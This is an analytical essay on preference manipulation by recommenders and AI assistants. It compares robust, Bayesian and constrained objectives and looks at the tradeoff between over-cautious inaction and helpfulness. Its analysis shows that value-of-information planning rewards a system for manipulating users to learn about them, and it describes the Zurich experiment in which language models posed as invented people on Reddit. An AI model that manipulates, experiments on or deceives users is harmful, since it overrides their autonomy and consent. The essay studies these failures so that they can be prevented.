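A designer without a good holdout could simulate two copies of each user, one that uses the system and one that doesn't. At each step, the opponent would have to choose the same model for both. If the system did nothing, the copies would develop identically and there would be no penalty. The opponent could still switch models between steps, so some excess pessimism would remain. The calculation would also be much larger, because a model with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states.

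### Minimising regret instead

The *regret* of a policy under some model is how far its score falls short of the best score available under that model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule that other researchers had proposed as a way to avoid overly conservative policies. In the running example, the best available scores are 6, 5 and 9, which give these regrets:

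| Policy | Regret if drift is 4 | Regret if drift is 10 | Regret if drift is 18 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Inaction | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Minimax regret chooses A. Worst-case design rejected A because its lowest score was one point below that of inaction, without counting the 6 extra points A would earn if the drift were 18. Minimax regret counts those points as a loss from doing nothing, and that loss is larger than any loss from wrongly choosing A.

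But if the true drift is 4, A is the manipulative policy. Minimax regret is less conservative here in the sense that it accepts a risk of manipulating people in return for serving them better if the risk doesn't materialise. This is reasonable only if the penalty strength reflects how bad the manipulation would be. If the penalty were more than 0.625 per point of departure, instead of 0.5, minimax regret would choose inaction too. Worst-case design is at least as sensitive to the penalty strength, and would choose A if the penalty were less than about 0.44 per point.

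Minimax regret can also lead to a different choice when the designer adds an option that the platform doesn't adopt. Suppose an engineer proposes a policy C, which has a task value of 9 and raises interest by 4 points. It scores 9 if the drift is 4, 6 if it is 10 and 2 if it is 18. Because C raises the best score against which regret is measured, the largest regrets become 7 for A, 8 for B, 6 for inaction and 7 for C. The platform now chooses inaction instead of A, although the proposal adds no information about users. Under worst-case design, the platform chooses inaction with or without C.

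Regret is also difficult to compute for the kinds of model discussed here. Rigter and colleagues can minimise it exactly if the uncertainties are independent, but if they are coupled, a better solution takes more computing time. Using a single number for a user's impressionability couples the uncertainties in all states, because they all depend on that number.

### Rules between the average and the worst case

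Under worst-case design, a single improbable model can determine the whole design. A designer who can assign probabilities to the models can use softer rules. Suppose that, on the evidence, there is a 60% chance of a drift of 4, a 30% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of 18.

*Conditional value at risk* averages the scores over the worst cases up to some total probability. For B, the worst half consists of the 10% chance of scoring 1, the 30% chance of scoring 5 and another 10% in which it scores 6. The average is 4.4, compared with 2 for A and 3 for inaction, so B ranks first. If the designer considers only the worst tenth, B's average falls to 1 and inaction ranks first again.

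*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) combines this measure with the ordinary average and lets the user set the weight on each. In the paper's experiments, the combined method performed better overall than a worst-case method and a method that ignored risk. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to larger problems with continuous states and actions. In both papers, the uncertainty is about which reward function is correct. A preference penalty would need probabilities for models of how people's preferences change, and those probabilities are harder to estimate from behaviour.

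A *percentile criterion* ranks policies by the score each would reach with some chosen probability. With 90% probability, B scores at least 5, inaction scores 3 and A scores at least 2, so B wins here too. *Robust Markov Decision Process* credits Delage and Mannor with applying this criterion to uncertain transitions and rewards in 2010. The criterion's weakness is that it ignores how bad the remaining 10% might be. If B scored −100 under a drift of 18, its percentile score would still be 5, while its average over the worst half would fall to −15.8.

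### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses probabilities to decide which models belong in the set. Its idealised agent ranks models from most to least probable and adds them to the set until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. The agent then chooses the option with the highest worst-case score across the set. With the probabilities above and β at 0.85, the set contains only the drifts of 4 and 10, and the agent chooses B, whose lowest score is 5. With β at 0.95, the set also includes the drift of 18, and the agent chooses inaction.

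An agent this cautious may never discover anything better than what it already does, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent tends to let the mentor decide when the mentor might plausibly do much better than the agent's worst-case estimate of how well it would do itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

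The paper's main safety result is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The proof relies on models that agree with the true one until the event occurs, then predict no reward ever again. The agent's experience can't rule these models out until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids it.

A guarantee like this might be valuable for preferences, since designers find it hard to list every form of manipulation in advance. But it protects people only against unprecedented events, and on an old platform, earlier recommenders may already have manipulated users in the same way. A computation must also be able to detect the event from the record of the agent's actions and observations, and a change in someone's preferences may leave no clear sign there. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is impractical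 to compute except with very simple models.

### Robust methods already in use on models of users

Recent work applies robust methods to related problems. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing a fixed number of items for each user, aiming for recommendations that are both accurate and diverse. It takes a few seconds per user. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers while allowing for errors in the recorded preferences, and argues that more data is unlikely to remove this uncertainty. Both methods guard against misjudging what people want rather than misjudging how their wants will change.

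*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) describes how penalising a recommender during training for uncertainty in its user model makes it favour items it has already shown often, because the model's predictions are least uncertain for those items. A platform that adopted worst-case design to avoid influencing its users might therefore steer them all towards the same popular material. *DARLR* (2025) instead tries to reduce the effect of errors in a learned user model by continually correcting the estimated rewards with data from similar users.

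Robust methods don't always favour doing less. Jin and colleagues' robust method was more selective than the standard one in their study of job training, but not in their study of Head Start, an American programme for young children. There, a standard method that ignored hidden differences between families would have enrolled no children, while the robust method gave priority to children from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers. How a child would fare without Head Start is also uncertain, whereas under a preference penalty, inaction carries no penalty by definition.

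For language-model assistants, a worst case may be more useful as a test than as a training objective, because dynamic programming can't cover everything an assistant might write. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) trains a simulated user to expose an agent's weaknesses over a conversation. The simulated user may be difficult, but keeps to a genuine goal and doesn't try to break the agent's rules. A designer could adapt this to search for plausible users whom an assistant would manipulate. The search would need similar limits, or it would find only users so suggestible that no assistant could avoid influencing them.

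### When the true model is outside the set

The guarantees of worst-case design hold only if the ambiguity set contains the true model. Suppose a platform has refitted its forecast every year, as in the ratchet example, until it predicts a natural rise of 14 points when the true figure is 4. The platform has many users, so its confidence interval runs only from 12 to 16. Within that range, A's lowest score is 6, compared with 2 for B and 3 for inaction. The platform therefore adopts A with an apparent guarantee of 6, but A's true score is 2. More data of the same kind would only make the platform more confident in the wrong range.

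Cohen and Hutter raise a related objection to the earlier robust methods, which assume that the designer knows every transition probability to within some tolerance. Getting that knowledge would require observing the failures that the policy is supposed to avoid. For preferences, a designer would need records of people who had been exposed to a new form of persuasion to estimate precisely how people respond to it. Cohen and Hutter's own proofs avoid this requirement, but they assume that the true model is among those the agent considers. That assumption is safe only if the agent considers an enormous class of models, which makes the agent impractical.

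A real designer has to work with a much smaller set of models and look for signs that it is too small. The most direct sign is an outcome that is very unlikely under every model in the set. If a holdout group's interest rises by 4 points when all the models predict at least 12, the designer should widen the set before trusting any worst-case score. This check is less likely to reveal errors about a small minority of unusual users, because they barely affect the group's average.

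## Averaging over uncertain models, and the incentive to experiment on users

Worst-case design ignores how likely each forecast is. In the running example, it led the platform to do nothing, even though policy B scores 6 under the most probable forecast and inaction scores 3. A Bayesian designer assigns a probability to each model of preference dynamics, updates the probabilities with evidence about users, and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. This avoids much of the excess caution, but it also makes knowledge about users valuable to the system, and one way to get that knowledge is to influence them and observe the results.

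### Weighting the forecasts

The designer begins with a *prior*, which is the probability p(M) of each model M before any data. After a history *h* of observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) · p(M)

A model gains probability if it made the observed behaviour likely. The designer then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ over M of p(M | h) · [V(π, M) − λ · D(π, M)]

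Suppose the posterior gives the three forecasts the same probabilities as in the previous section.

| Policy | Drift 4 (60%) | Drift 10 (30%) | Drift 18 (10%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3.6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Inaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Best choice if the drift were known | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 |

B wins. A and B score the same at a drift of 10, so the choice between them depends only on the other two forecasts. B is better whenever a drift of 4 is more than twice as probable as a drift of 18.

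The designer has to average the scores rather than the forecasts. Measured against the average forecast of 7.2 points, B would appear to score 6.4 instead of 5.2. This is because B overshoots a drift of 4 and undershoots a drift of 10 or 18, and these departures partly cancel if the designer averages the forecasts first.

Updating can be slow. Suppose, as in the earlier holdout example, that yearly changes in people's interest have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the platform leaves one user alone and that user's interest rises by 12 points, the probability of a drift of 4 falls only from 60% to 58%. If it leaves 25 users alone and their interest rises by an average of 12 points, the three probabilities become about 21%, 70% and 9%, and B would still win by 4.9 to 4.7.

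### Planning to learn

A real system acts, observes how users respond and acts again, so it can score higher by planning for what it will find out. The *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* allows for this by making the system's beliefs part of the state. It replaces the state *s* with the pair (*s*, *h*), because the history *h* determines the posterior. The probability of the next state is then an average over the models:

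T(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ over M of p(M | h) · T_M(s′ | s, a)

Each action now changes the world, including the user, and also adds to the history, which changes the system's later beliefs and actions.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward, or use energy to travel to a nearby bush that has a one in ten chance of having better food. If the caterpillar values later meals enough, the trip is worthwhile, because it can stay if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed permanently. If it discounts later meals heavily, it eats where it is and never learns whether the bush has better food.

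Lidayan and colleagues define the *value of information* as the extra return the system can expect from its present state because of what it has learned since the start. Watching television may provide plenty of information, but that information has no value if it can't help the system get a higher return.

If the platform in the running example could learn the true drift before choosing a policy, its expected score would rise from 5.2 to 6.0, a gain of 0.8 per user. All of that gain comes from the 10% chance that the drift is 18, when switching from B to A raises the score from 1 to 9. Learning whether the drift is 4 or 10 would not raise the score, because no policy beats B in either case.

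A fallible answer is worth much less. Suppose a test indicates whether the drift is 18 and is equally reliable whatever the truth. The test is worth 0.48 per user if it is right 90% of the time, and 0.16 if it is right 80% of the time. At 75% it is worth nothing, because the platform could do no better than choose B whatever the result.

Exact planning of this kind is rarely practical, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a shortcut that Dearden and colleagues proposed in 1999. For each action, their method adds to the expected reward an estimate of the value of perfect information, which is an upper limit on what one step of exploration can gain. The method looks only one step ahead, so it can miss what a series of exploratory actions would reveal.

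Lidayan and colleagues point out that commonly used reinforcement learning algorithms don't account for the value of information. Ordinary training might still produce a system that experiments on users. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, a system trains across many environments and learns a strategy for learning in new ones. Training a recommender or assistant across many users, with a record of each one, is similar. If a provocative suggestion early on makes later suggestions more successful, training will favour it, even though nobody gave the system a prior or told it to experiment.

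### When an experiment pays for itself

If one answer about natural drift applies to 1,000 users, it is worth 800 points. A Bayes-adaptive system will run any probe whose loss, measured by the system's own objective, is smaller than the value of the information gained.

The platform could find the answer by leaving some users alone for a year, which has an expected score 2.2 points per user lower than B's. Alternatively, it could apply policy A for the year, which raises interest by 20 points, then stop recommending the topic for a month to see whether users return to it on their own. Most will if they would have become enthusiasts anyway; otherwise, much of their new interest may fade. Applying A for the year lowers the expected score by 1.6 points per user, and the month of inaction lowers it by about 0.2 more.

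Leaving 100 test users alone loses 220 points and pushing them loses about 180, both far less than 800. If the two experiments are equally informative, pushing scores better under the objective, so the system would manipulate people to learn how they would have changed without manipulation.

The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the loss of 180 already includes it. If the true drift is 4, the push moves each test user 16 points beyond it and incurs a penalty of 8. A penalty only reduces the net benefit of influencing users, and the value of the information can outweigh that reduction.

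The incentive grows with the number of users. With a million users, the same answer is worth 800,000 points, while the test still needs only 100 people. If every user has a different rate of drift, however, an answer about one person helps only that person. Better service then gains 0.8 points a year, so a probe that loses 1.8 points doesn't make up that loss until the third year. An assistant that will work with someone for a decade therefore has more reason to test them early than one that will talk to them once.

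A designer can't simply forbid exploration. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) argues that an effective recommender generally has to reduce its uncertainty actively, by exploring or by asking users about their preferences. A music service that never plays anything unfamiliar can't discover that someone new to jazz would love it. The objectionable experiments are those that get their information by changing what the person likes.

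### Where the average misleads

An option can have a high expected score despite a small chance of serious harm. Suppose recommending the topic, under either A or B, carries a 2% chance of producing a compulsion that lowers the score by 100 points. B's expected score falls to 3.2, which is still higher than the 3 for inaction.

The figure of 2% could mean that 20,000 people in every million will develop the compulsion, or that there is a 2% chance that the topic is dangerous to everyone. The expected score is 3.2 in both cases, although a designer might be much more willing to accept one than the other. A defender of averaging could reply that the harm should be weighted more heavily. Inaction does score higher if the compulsion subtracts more than 110 points, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure the harm precisely enough to distinguish 100 from 110.

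A prior, like an ambiguity set, can exclude the true model. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability it gave to the data, so a model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose the designer considers only drifts of 12 and 18 when the true drift is 4. As the platform observes more people it has left alone, the posterior converges on 12, the closer of the two, and the platform adopts the manipulative policy A.

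A Bayes-adaptive system would also stop looking for the error, because it calculates the value of information from its own posterior. Once it is almost certain of 12, it calculates that further evidence is worth nothing, so its objective gives it no reason to check the model against a holdout group.

Some uncertainty also remains however much behaviour the system observes. Suppose a user watches more and more gambling videos. One model attributes this to growing enjoyment and another to compulsion. Both predict exactly the same clicks, so under Bayes' rule the ratio between their probabilities stays where the designer originally set it. Boutilier and colleagues call uncertainty *resolvable* if enough accessible data could eliminate it, for example by asking the user. Whether uncertainty is resolvable therefore depends on which data the designer can get, and in this case an honest conversation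 about gambling might distinguish the two models.

If no observation could distinguish two models, the system has no incentive to experiment, because no result would change its policy. The danger is greater when only a drastic test could distinguish them. For example, suppose people who enjoy videos and people who watch them compulsively would react differently only if the videos suddenly disappeared. The system could then learn which model is right only by cutting someone off without warning.

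### Experiments that people have already run on users

Companies and academics have run experiments of this kind without any automated planner. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. It hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group, and some that contained negative words from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

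Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their updates was 0.1 percentage points lower and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. When the software hid negative posts instead, the share of negative words was 0.07 points lower and the share of positive words was 0.06 points higher. The largest of these effects was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The researchers counted words, so the study is better evidence about what people posted than about how they felt.

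The experiment also had a commercial purpose. Kramer and colleagues present it as one of the tests Facebook uses to develop its ranking algorithm, in this case to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their control group, a useful finding for a company that depends on people posting.

The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they created their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that the study fell outside its programme for protecting research participants because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, reports that critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to the standard terms of service and that no third party had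 meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that American rules on research with human subjects did not bind Facebook as a private company, and the editors stood by their decision to publish. But he was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

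Some researchers worried about the effect of the criticism itself. Relias Media's *Special Report* cites a comment in *Nature* by Meyer, Lantos, London and colleagues, "Misjudgements will drive social trials underground". The title suggests that companies might respond by continuing to experiment but no longer publishing the results.

Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes a case that came to light in 2025. A team from the University of Zurich spent months posting comments written by language models in r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. To personalise the replies, the researchers used another language model to infer each target's gender,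 age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts.

The forum's moderators called this psychological manipulation and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The researchers said that a university ethics committee had approved the study and that its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

The researchers said there had been an ethical review, and the users had invited others to try to change their minds. But consenting to one kind of influence doesn't mean consenting to every other kind. The users had not agreed to argue with software that made false claims about its identity, and the forum's rules banned bots and required members to disclose AI-written comments.

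Outsiders can't easily tell how often AI companies run comparable tests on their assistants' users, because a company can compare two versions without publishing anything. People planned the Facebook and Zurich experiments, so a committee could have examined the plans. A Bayes-adaptive system would choose its probes one at a time among its ordinary recommendations, without a written protocol, so a reviewer would have to examine the objective and the kinds of probe it allows.

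### Learning from data that already exist

The simplest restriction is to make the system plan as though its beliefs will never change. Engineers can still update the model from records of ordinary service, but the system does not score a plan higher for producing informative records. In the running example, this restriction loses at most 0.8 points per user.

Existing records can support causal conclusions if something outside the platform, such as the weather, has varied conditions for users as an experiment would. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) reports, using data from millions of Facebook users, that rain changes the emotional content of people's status messages and also affects the messages of their friends in other cities where it isn't raining. Kramer co-wrote the paper, which appeared three months before the report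 on the altered news feeds.

Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, avoided manipulation for explicitly ethical reasons. They randomly sampled Twitter users over one week in September 2014 and compared what these users saw and posted with a *null model*, a statistical estimate of the pattern expected without contagion.

Natural experiments and null models both have limits. Rain can affect someone's mood but is unlikely to make them a jazz enthusiast, and the designer can't arrange a natural experiment for each new question. A null model removes only the confounding factors it was built to account for. If passive records come from an established recommender, they also reflect that recommender's past influence.

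### Exploration budgets

A budget allows some active learning while limiting how far it can move anyone. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on total influence, B, and a limit on the influence at any one step, δ_max. If θₜ is the person's preferences at step *t* and *d* is a measure of distance, the policy π has to satisfy

Σₜ d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]) ≤ B

and each term in the sum has to be no more than δ_max. They intend this as a limit on influence in general, but it would also cover experiments.

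As written, the formula has a serious gap because it compares average preferences. A system could flip a coin for each user and strengthen their interest by 20 points on heads or weaken it by 20 on tails. If the two effects cancel on average, the formula gives an influence of zero, even though the system has moved every user by 20 points. A designer can close the gap by measuring the distance for each possible outcome first and then averaging those distances.

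Whether a policy fits the budget also depends on the uncertain forecast. Policy A moves users 16 points away from natural drift if the drift is 4, but 2 points if it is 18. If the designer requires every policy to stay within 12 points under all three forecasts, the budget rules out A, even as a probe, and permits B.

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish the actions a system chooses from the design of the interaction, such as how options are framed. Designers and institutions control that design, so a budget on the system's actions would not restrain employees who test two versions of an interface on the public.

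### Trials with consent

People can agree to take part in experiments that would be wrong to run on them secretly. The platform could explain that it will vary how much of a topic they see, let them leave at any time, and have an outside committee review the plan. But the results may not apply to other users, because volunteers may be harder to influence or more curious, and people may behave differently when they know someone is studying their tastes.

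Detecting small effects also requires large trials. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook could easily reach that size because it didn't have to ask users to take part. A company that recruits volunteers may only be able to detect larger effects.

Holdout groups also raise a question of consent, even though they expose nobody to a new influence. Under the designer's current probabilities, each member loses 2.2 points of expected value by going without policy B. But a platform that launches a recommender without a holdout also experiments on its users, and it gives up the comparison that might reveal harm. A holdout is easier to justify if its members know about it and can switch to the ordinary service, although the comparison weakens as people switch.

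### Risk-averse planning

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the expected score with conditional value at risk, which is the average score over the worst cases up to a total probability α. They prove that this equals the expected score against an opponent who can multiply the probability of any course of events by up to 1/α. If α is one half, the opponent can double probabilities. Against policy B, the opponent would raise the chance of a drift of 18 from 10% to 20% and of a drift of 10 from 30% to 60%, leaving 20% for a drift of 4. B's expected score then falls from 5.2 to 4.4, which is its average over the worst half.

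The opponent can make a bad model more probable, make bad luck more probable within a model, or do both. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers only the first possibility, because it averages the score under each model before selecting the worst models. If every model predicts that 2% of users will develop a compulsion, that method doesn't single those users out. The method of Rigter and colleagues can, but only if the designer applies it to each user's score separately rather than to the total over a million users.

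Risk aversion doesn't remove the incentive to experiment, and it can make it stronger. When the designer considers only the worst half of cases, knowing the true drift raises the best available score from 4.4 to 5.4, a gain of 1.0 per user instead of 0.8. When the designer considers only the worst tenth, the score rises from 3 to 5, a gain of 2.0. Uncertainty lowers a cautious planner's score more, so the planner gains more from resolving it. The planner also gives more weight to the risks of the probe, but whether that is enough to prevent the probe depends on the numbers.

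### Denying credit for the information

A designer might try to discourage experiments by adding a term to the reward. Lidayan and colleagues study terms of the form γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), where φ rates how desirable a history is. They prove that such terms never change which learning strategy is optimal. This protects against systems that pursue the added reward instead of the real task, but it also prevents the terms from discouraging an experiment that is optimal without them. Other common additions would make matters worse. Rewarding a system for observations it failed to predict can leave it stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, and the same reward would encourage a recommender to provoke erratic reactions from users.

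The designer therefore has to change which consequences count. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues already give a system no reward for later clicks it gains by changing preferences. A designer could extend this to information by scoring the system's later decisions as though it had learned only what users would have revealed if their preferences had developed under the default action. The push on 100 users would then lower the system's score by about 180 points and bring no credited benefit, so the system would not do it. It isn't clear that anyone has tried this extension.

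Playing someone an unfamiliar record can reveal that they like jazz and also make them like it a little more. The system should get credit for the discovery but not for the change. To separate the two, the designer has to simulate how the person would have responded if their tastes hadn't changed. That simulation needs a model of how preferences change, but the experiment was worthwhile because that model was uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that mild assumptions could sometimes bound such effects when experiments can't identify them. A cautious designer could then give credit only for information the system would have gained under every plausible model, but this would also discourage some harmless attempts to find out what people enjoy.

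## What caution costs in helpfulness

Many of the safeguards described so far protect users by making the system do less. In the running example, worst-case design led to inaction instead of policy B, which scored 3 points higher under the most probable forecast. Better data on natural drift might recover those 3 points, but it can't fix the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper. They compare eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. Each objective either rewards influence that the user may not want or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction.

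### Eight objectives compared

The table applies the eight objectives to Bob, whom conspiracy content turns into a conspiracy theorist. The last column assumes more than two steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score of each step by the preferences the person has at that step | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy | Always show the content |
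| Final reward | The score of all steps by the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing | Always show the content |
| Initial reward | The score of all steps by the preferences the person starts with | It can lock the person in, or lead them into a life they come to hate | Do nothing if he starts with his original preferences; always show the content if he starts with the altered ones |
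| Natural-shifts reward | The score of all steps by the preferences the person would have had under inaction | The system can't help people improve on natural drift, and may still influence them badly | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave preferences to develop exactly as under inaction | It often permits only inaction | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The score of the next step alone, by current preferences | It can still favour clickbait, and it makes the system less capable | Do nothing while he has his original preferences; show the content while he has the altered ones |
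| Privileged reward | The score of all steps by one set of preferences that the designer selects | The designer has to know which set is right | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | No single total; the policy must satisfy every version of the person that the system could bring about | It often permits only inaction | Do nothing |

Under four of the objectives, the AI always leaves the original Bob alone, and under the myopic one it does so unless something else changes him first. But these objectives aren't necessarily safe in other cases. An AI optimising natural-shifts reward, the objective closest to the two designs of 2022, still persuades Derek to become a poet and favours clickbait in another of the paper's examples.

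Final reward is the objective most relevant to language-model assistants. In standard training from human feedback, people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues therefore regard this training as similar to optimising final reward, though the match depends on several simplifying assumptions. Their examples, which have only a handful of states and actions, prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

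### How initial preferences can lock a person in

Scoring everything by the user's initial preferences looks like a way to remove the incentive to change them, since the system gains nothing from what the user wants later. If θ₀ is the user's evaluating state at the start, the system maximises the sum over all steps of

R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

This works for Bob only if he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the designer learned his preferences. If he already was, each step of conspiracy content scores 100 and each step of inaction scores −100, so the system shows him the content every time. If he returned to his earlier outlook, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

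Learning Bob's preferences afresh every year may not free him from conspiracy content, because after a year of watching it he will probably say that he wants more.

Lock-in can also mean keeping people away from things they might come to like. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot cook soup together in a video game. The person at first cares only about delivering finished dishes, but each onion they put in a pot makes them enjoy that job more. Their interest in onions starts at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a single onion would raise it to one half. In a corner of the kitchen, they notice that they could easily carry an onion back, which would help the team's score. A robot trained on their initial preferences has a reason to block them, because after adding the onion they would want to spend time on a job that has no value under those preferences.

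Initial-reward scoring uses what a person wanted at the start, but doesn't account for whether they wanted to be held to it. Alice did, and asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. A defender of initial preferences could cite her case, since an assistant that scored everything by those preferences would have kept its promise to her. But Bob made no such request, and the scoring treats him the same way.

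### A ban on any influence

Constrained real-time reward lets the system satisfy people as they are at each moment, provided that it doesn't change them. In the notation of the first section, the policy π must satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

where π₀ is the inaction policy. The two sides must match exactly, which has the same effect as raising the penalty strength λ without limit. In all five of the toy examples for which Carroll and colleagues list the best policies, the best one under this rule is inaction.

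The running example shows why the rule is so restrictive. If interest would naturally rise by 4 points and policy B raises it by 6, B breaks the rule by 2 points. The platform then has to fall back on inaction, and its score drops from 6 to 3, even though the forecast is perfect and B has little influence on anyone's interest. The rule treats policy A, which breaks it by 16 points, the same way.

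The ban would be even stricter for an assistant, because the evaluating state θ can include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Read literally, the rule would stop an assistant from telling a traveller that their train has been cancelled, since the news changes the traveller's beliefs and probably their mood. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what a person values. A designer who could leave beliefs out of θ would permit far more useful behaviour, but would need another safeguard against deception by the assistant.

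### Giving every version of the person a veto

ParetoUD takes a different approach, in which the system may influence people if nobody they could become would object. The letters UD stand for *unambiguous desirability*. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π when evaluating state θ judges every step, the policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

A state is reachable if some policy could bring it about. The designer then picks a passing policy that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one version's standards without being worse by another's.

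ParetoUD is attractive because the designer never has to compare scores given by different versions of a person. Carroll and colleagues show how such comparisons can go wrong. In their example, two versions of a person both score inaction 5 points higher than influence. One scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the other scores them 25 and 20. Real-time reward still favours influence at every step but the last, because influence produces the version that gives higher scores. ParetoUD selects inaction, which both versions prefer.

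However, unanimity is rare. The original Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, so each showing lowers his score by 110 points relative to inaction. Even a policy that showed him the content once in a thousand steps would fail the test. The converted Bob wants the content, but his preference can't override the original Bob's veto. Likewise, the personal trainer can never nudge Diana, because the tired Diana would rather be left alone. In general, if even one reachable version of a person ranks inaction strictly above everything else, inaction is the only policy that passes.

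Versions of the person who never come to exist can also veto an action. Suppose a tutoring program could, by behaving badly enough, make a pupil despise mathematics. That version of the pupil is reachable and would score every lesson below no lesson, so the program couldn't teach mathematics, even if its actual lessons would never have that effect. A more persuasive system can bring about more versions of a person, so it tends to have fewer permitted actions.

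The rule doesn't always lead to inaction. Taylor, another of the paper's characters, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they took up, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore lets an assistant persuade Taylor to take up either career. It doesn't determine which, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide Taylor's career. If Taylor could also become someone who was content to drift, that version's preferences would rule out both careers.

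ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks harmful. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. ParetoUD selects a policy in which an assistant frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but his score by his new standard is −5, because he still misses his target and is now anxious about it.

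The reason appears to be that each version of the man compares drinking two units with drinking one. The anxiety that comes with a given target is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. They also acknowledge that their model gives people no direct way to score a change in their preferences, and this man might well object to becoming someone who worries about water.

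### Why a perfect forecast doesn't help

All these results assume that the designer knows every version of the person, every score and every transition probability, so the wrong forecasts discussed in earlier sections play no part here. ParetoUD leads to inaction because the versions of Bob disagree, and learning more about him would only show more precisely how much they disagree. Carroll and colleagues argue that the unrealistic assumption of full knowledge therefore strengthens their conclusion.

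If a cautious system does nothing, its designer should find out why. If B loses because natural drift might be 18 points, measuring drift in a holdout group could resolve the uncertainty and restore the service. If the system does nothing because the tired Diana objects to being nudged, the designer has to decide whether her objection should prevail.

Uncertainty makes the second problem worse, though. A designer who isn't sure which versions of a person are reachable has to include the doubtful ones to be safe, and each one added could veto more policies. Worst-case design, which requires a policy to pass under every model in an ambiguity set, would leave even fewer to choose from.

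### Whether to build the system at all

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy passes, designers should reflect on whether to build the system. This is a serious answer for a product that nobody needs. If every version of a recommender's user would be at least as well off without it, or if some versions would be clearly worse off with it, the company should plausibly have to justify the recommender.

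Kanwal and Tran reply that it is implausible to aim to prevent AI systems from influencing preferences. Any system that structures how people interact makes some actions easier and others harder, and over time this affects what people learn to want. They therefore treat influence as something to govern through limits on its size, speed and effects. They think ParetoUD shows that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers add an account of which changes are improvements.

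Their criticism holds, but it contains a small error. They say ParetoUD favours inaction because inaction leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but preferences also drift under inaction. Inaction always passes because the test compares each policy with inaction, and inaction can't do worse than itself.

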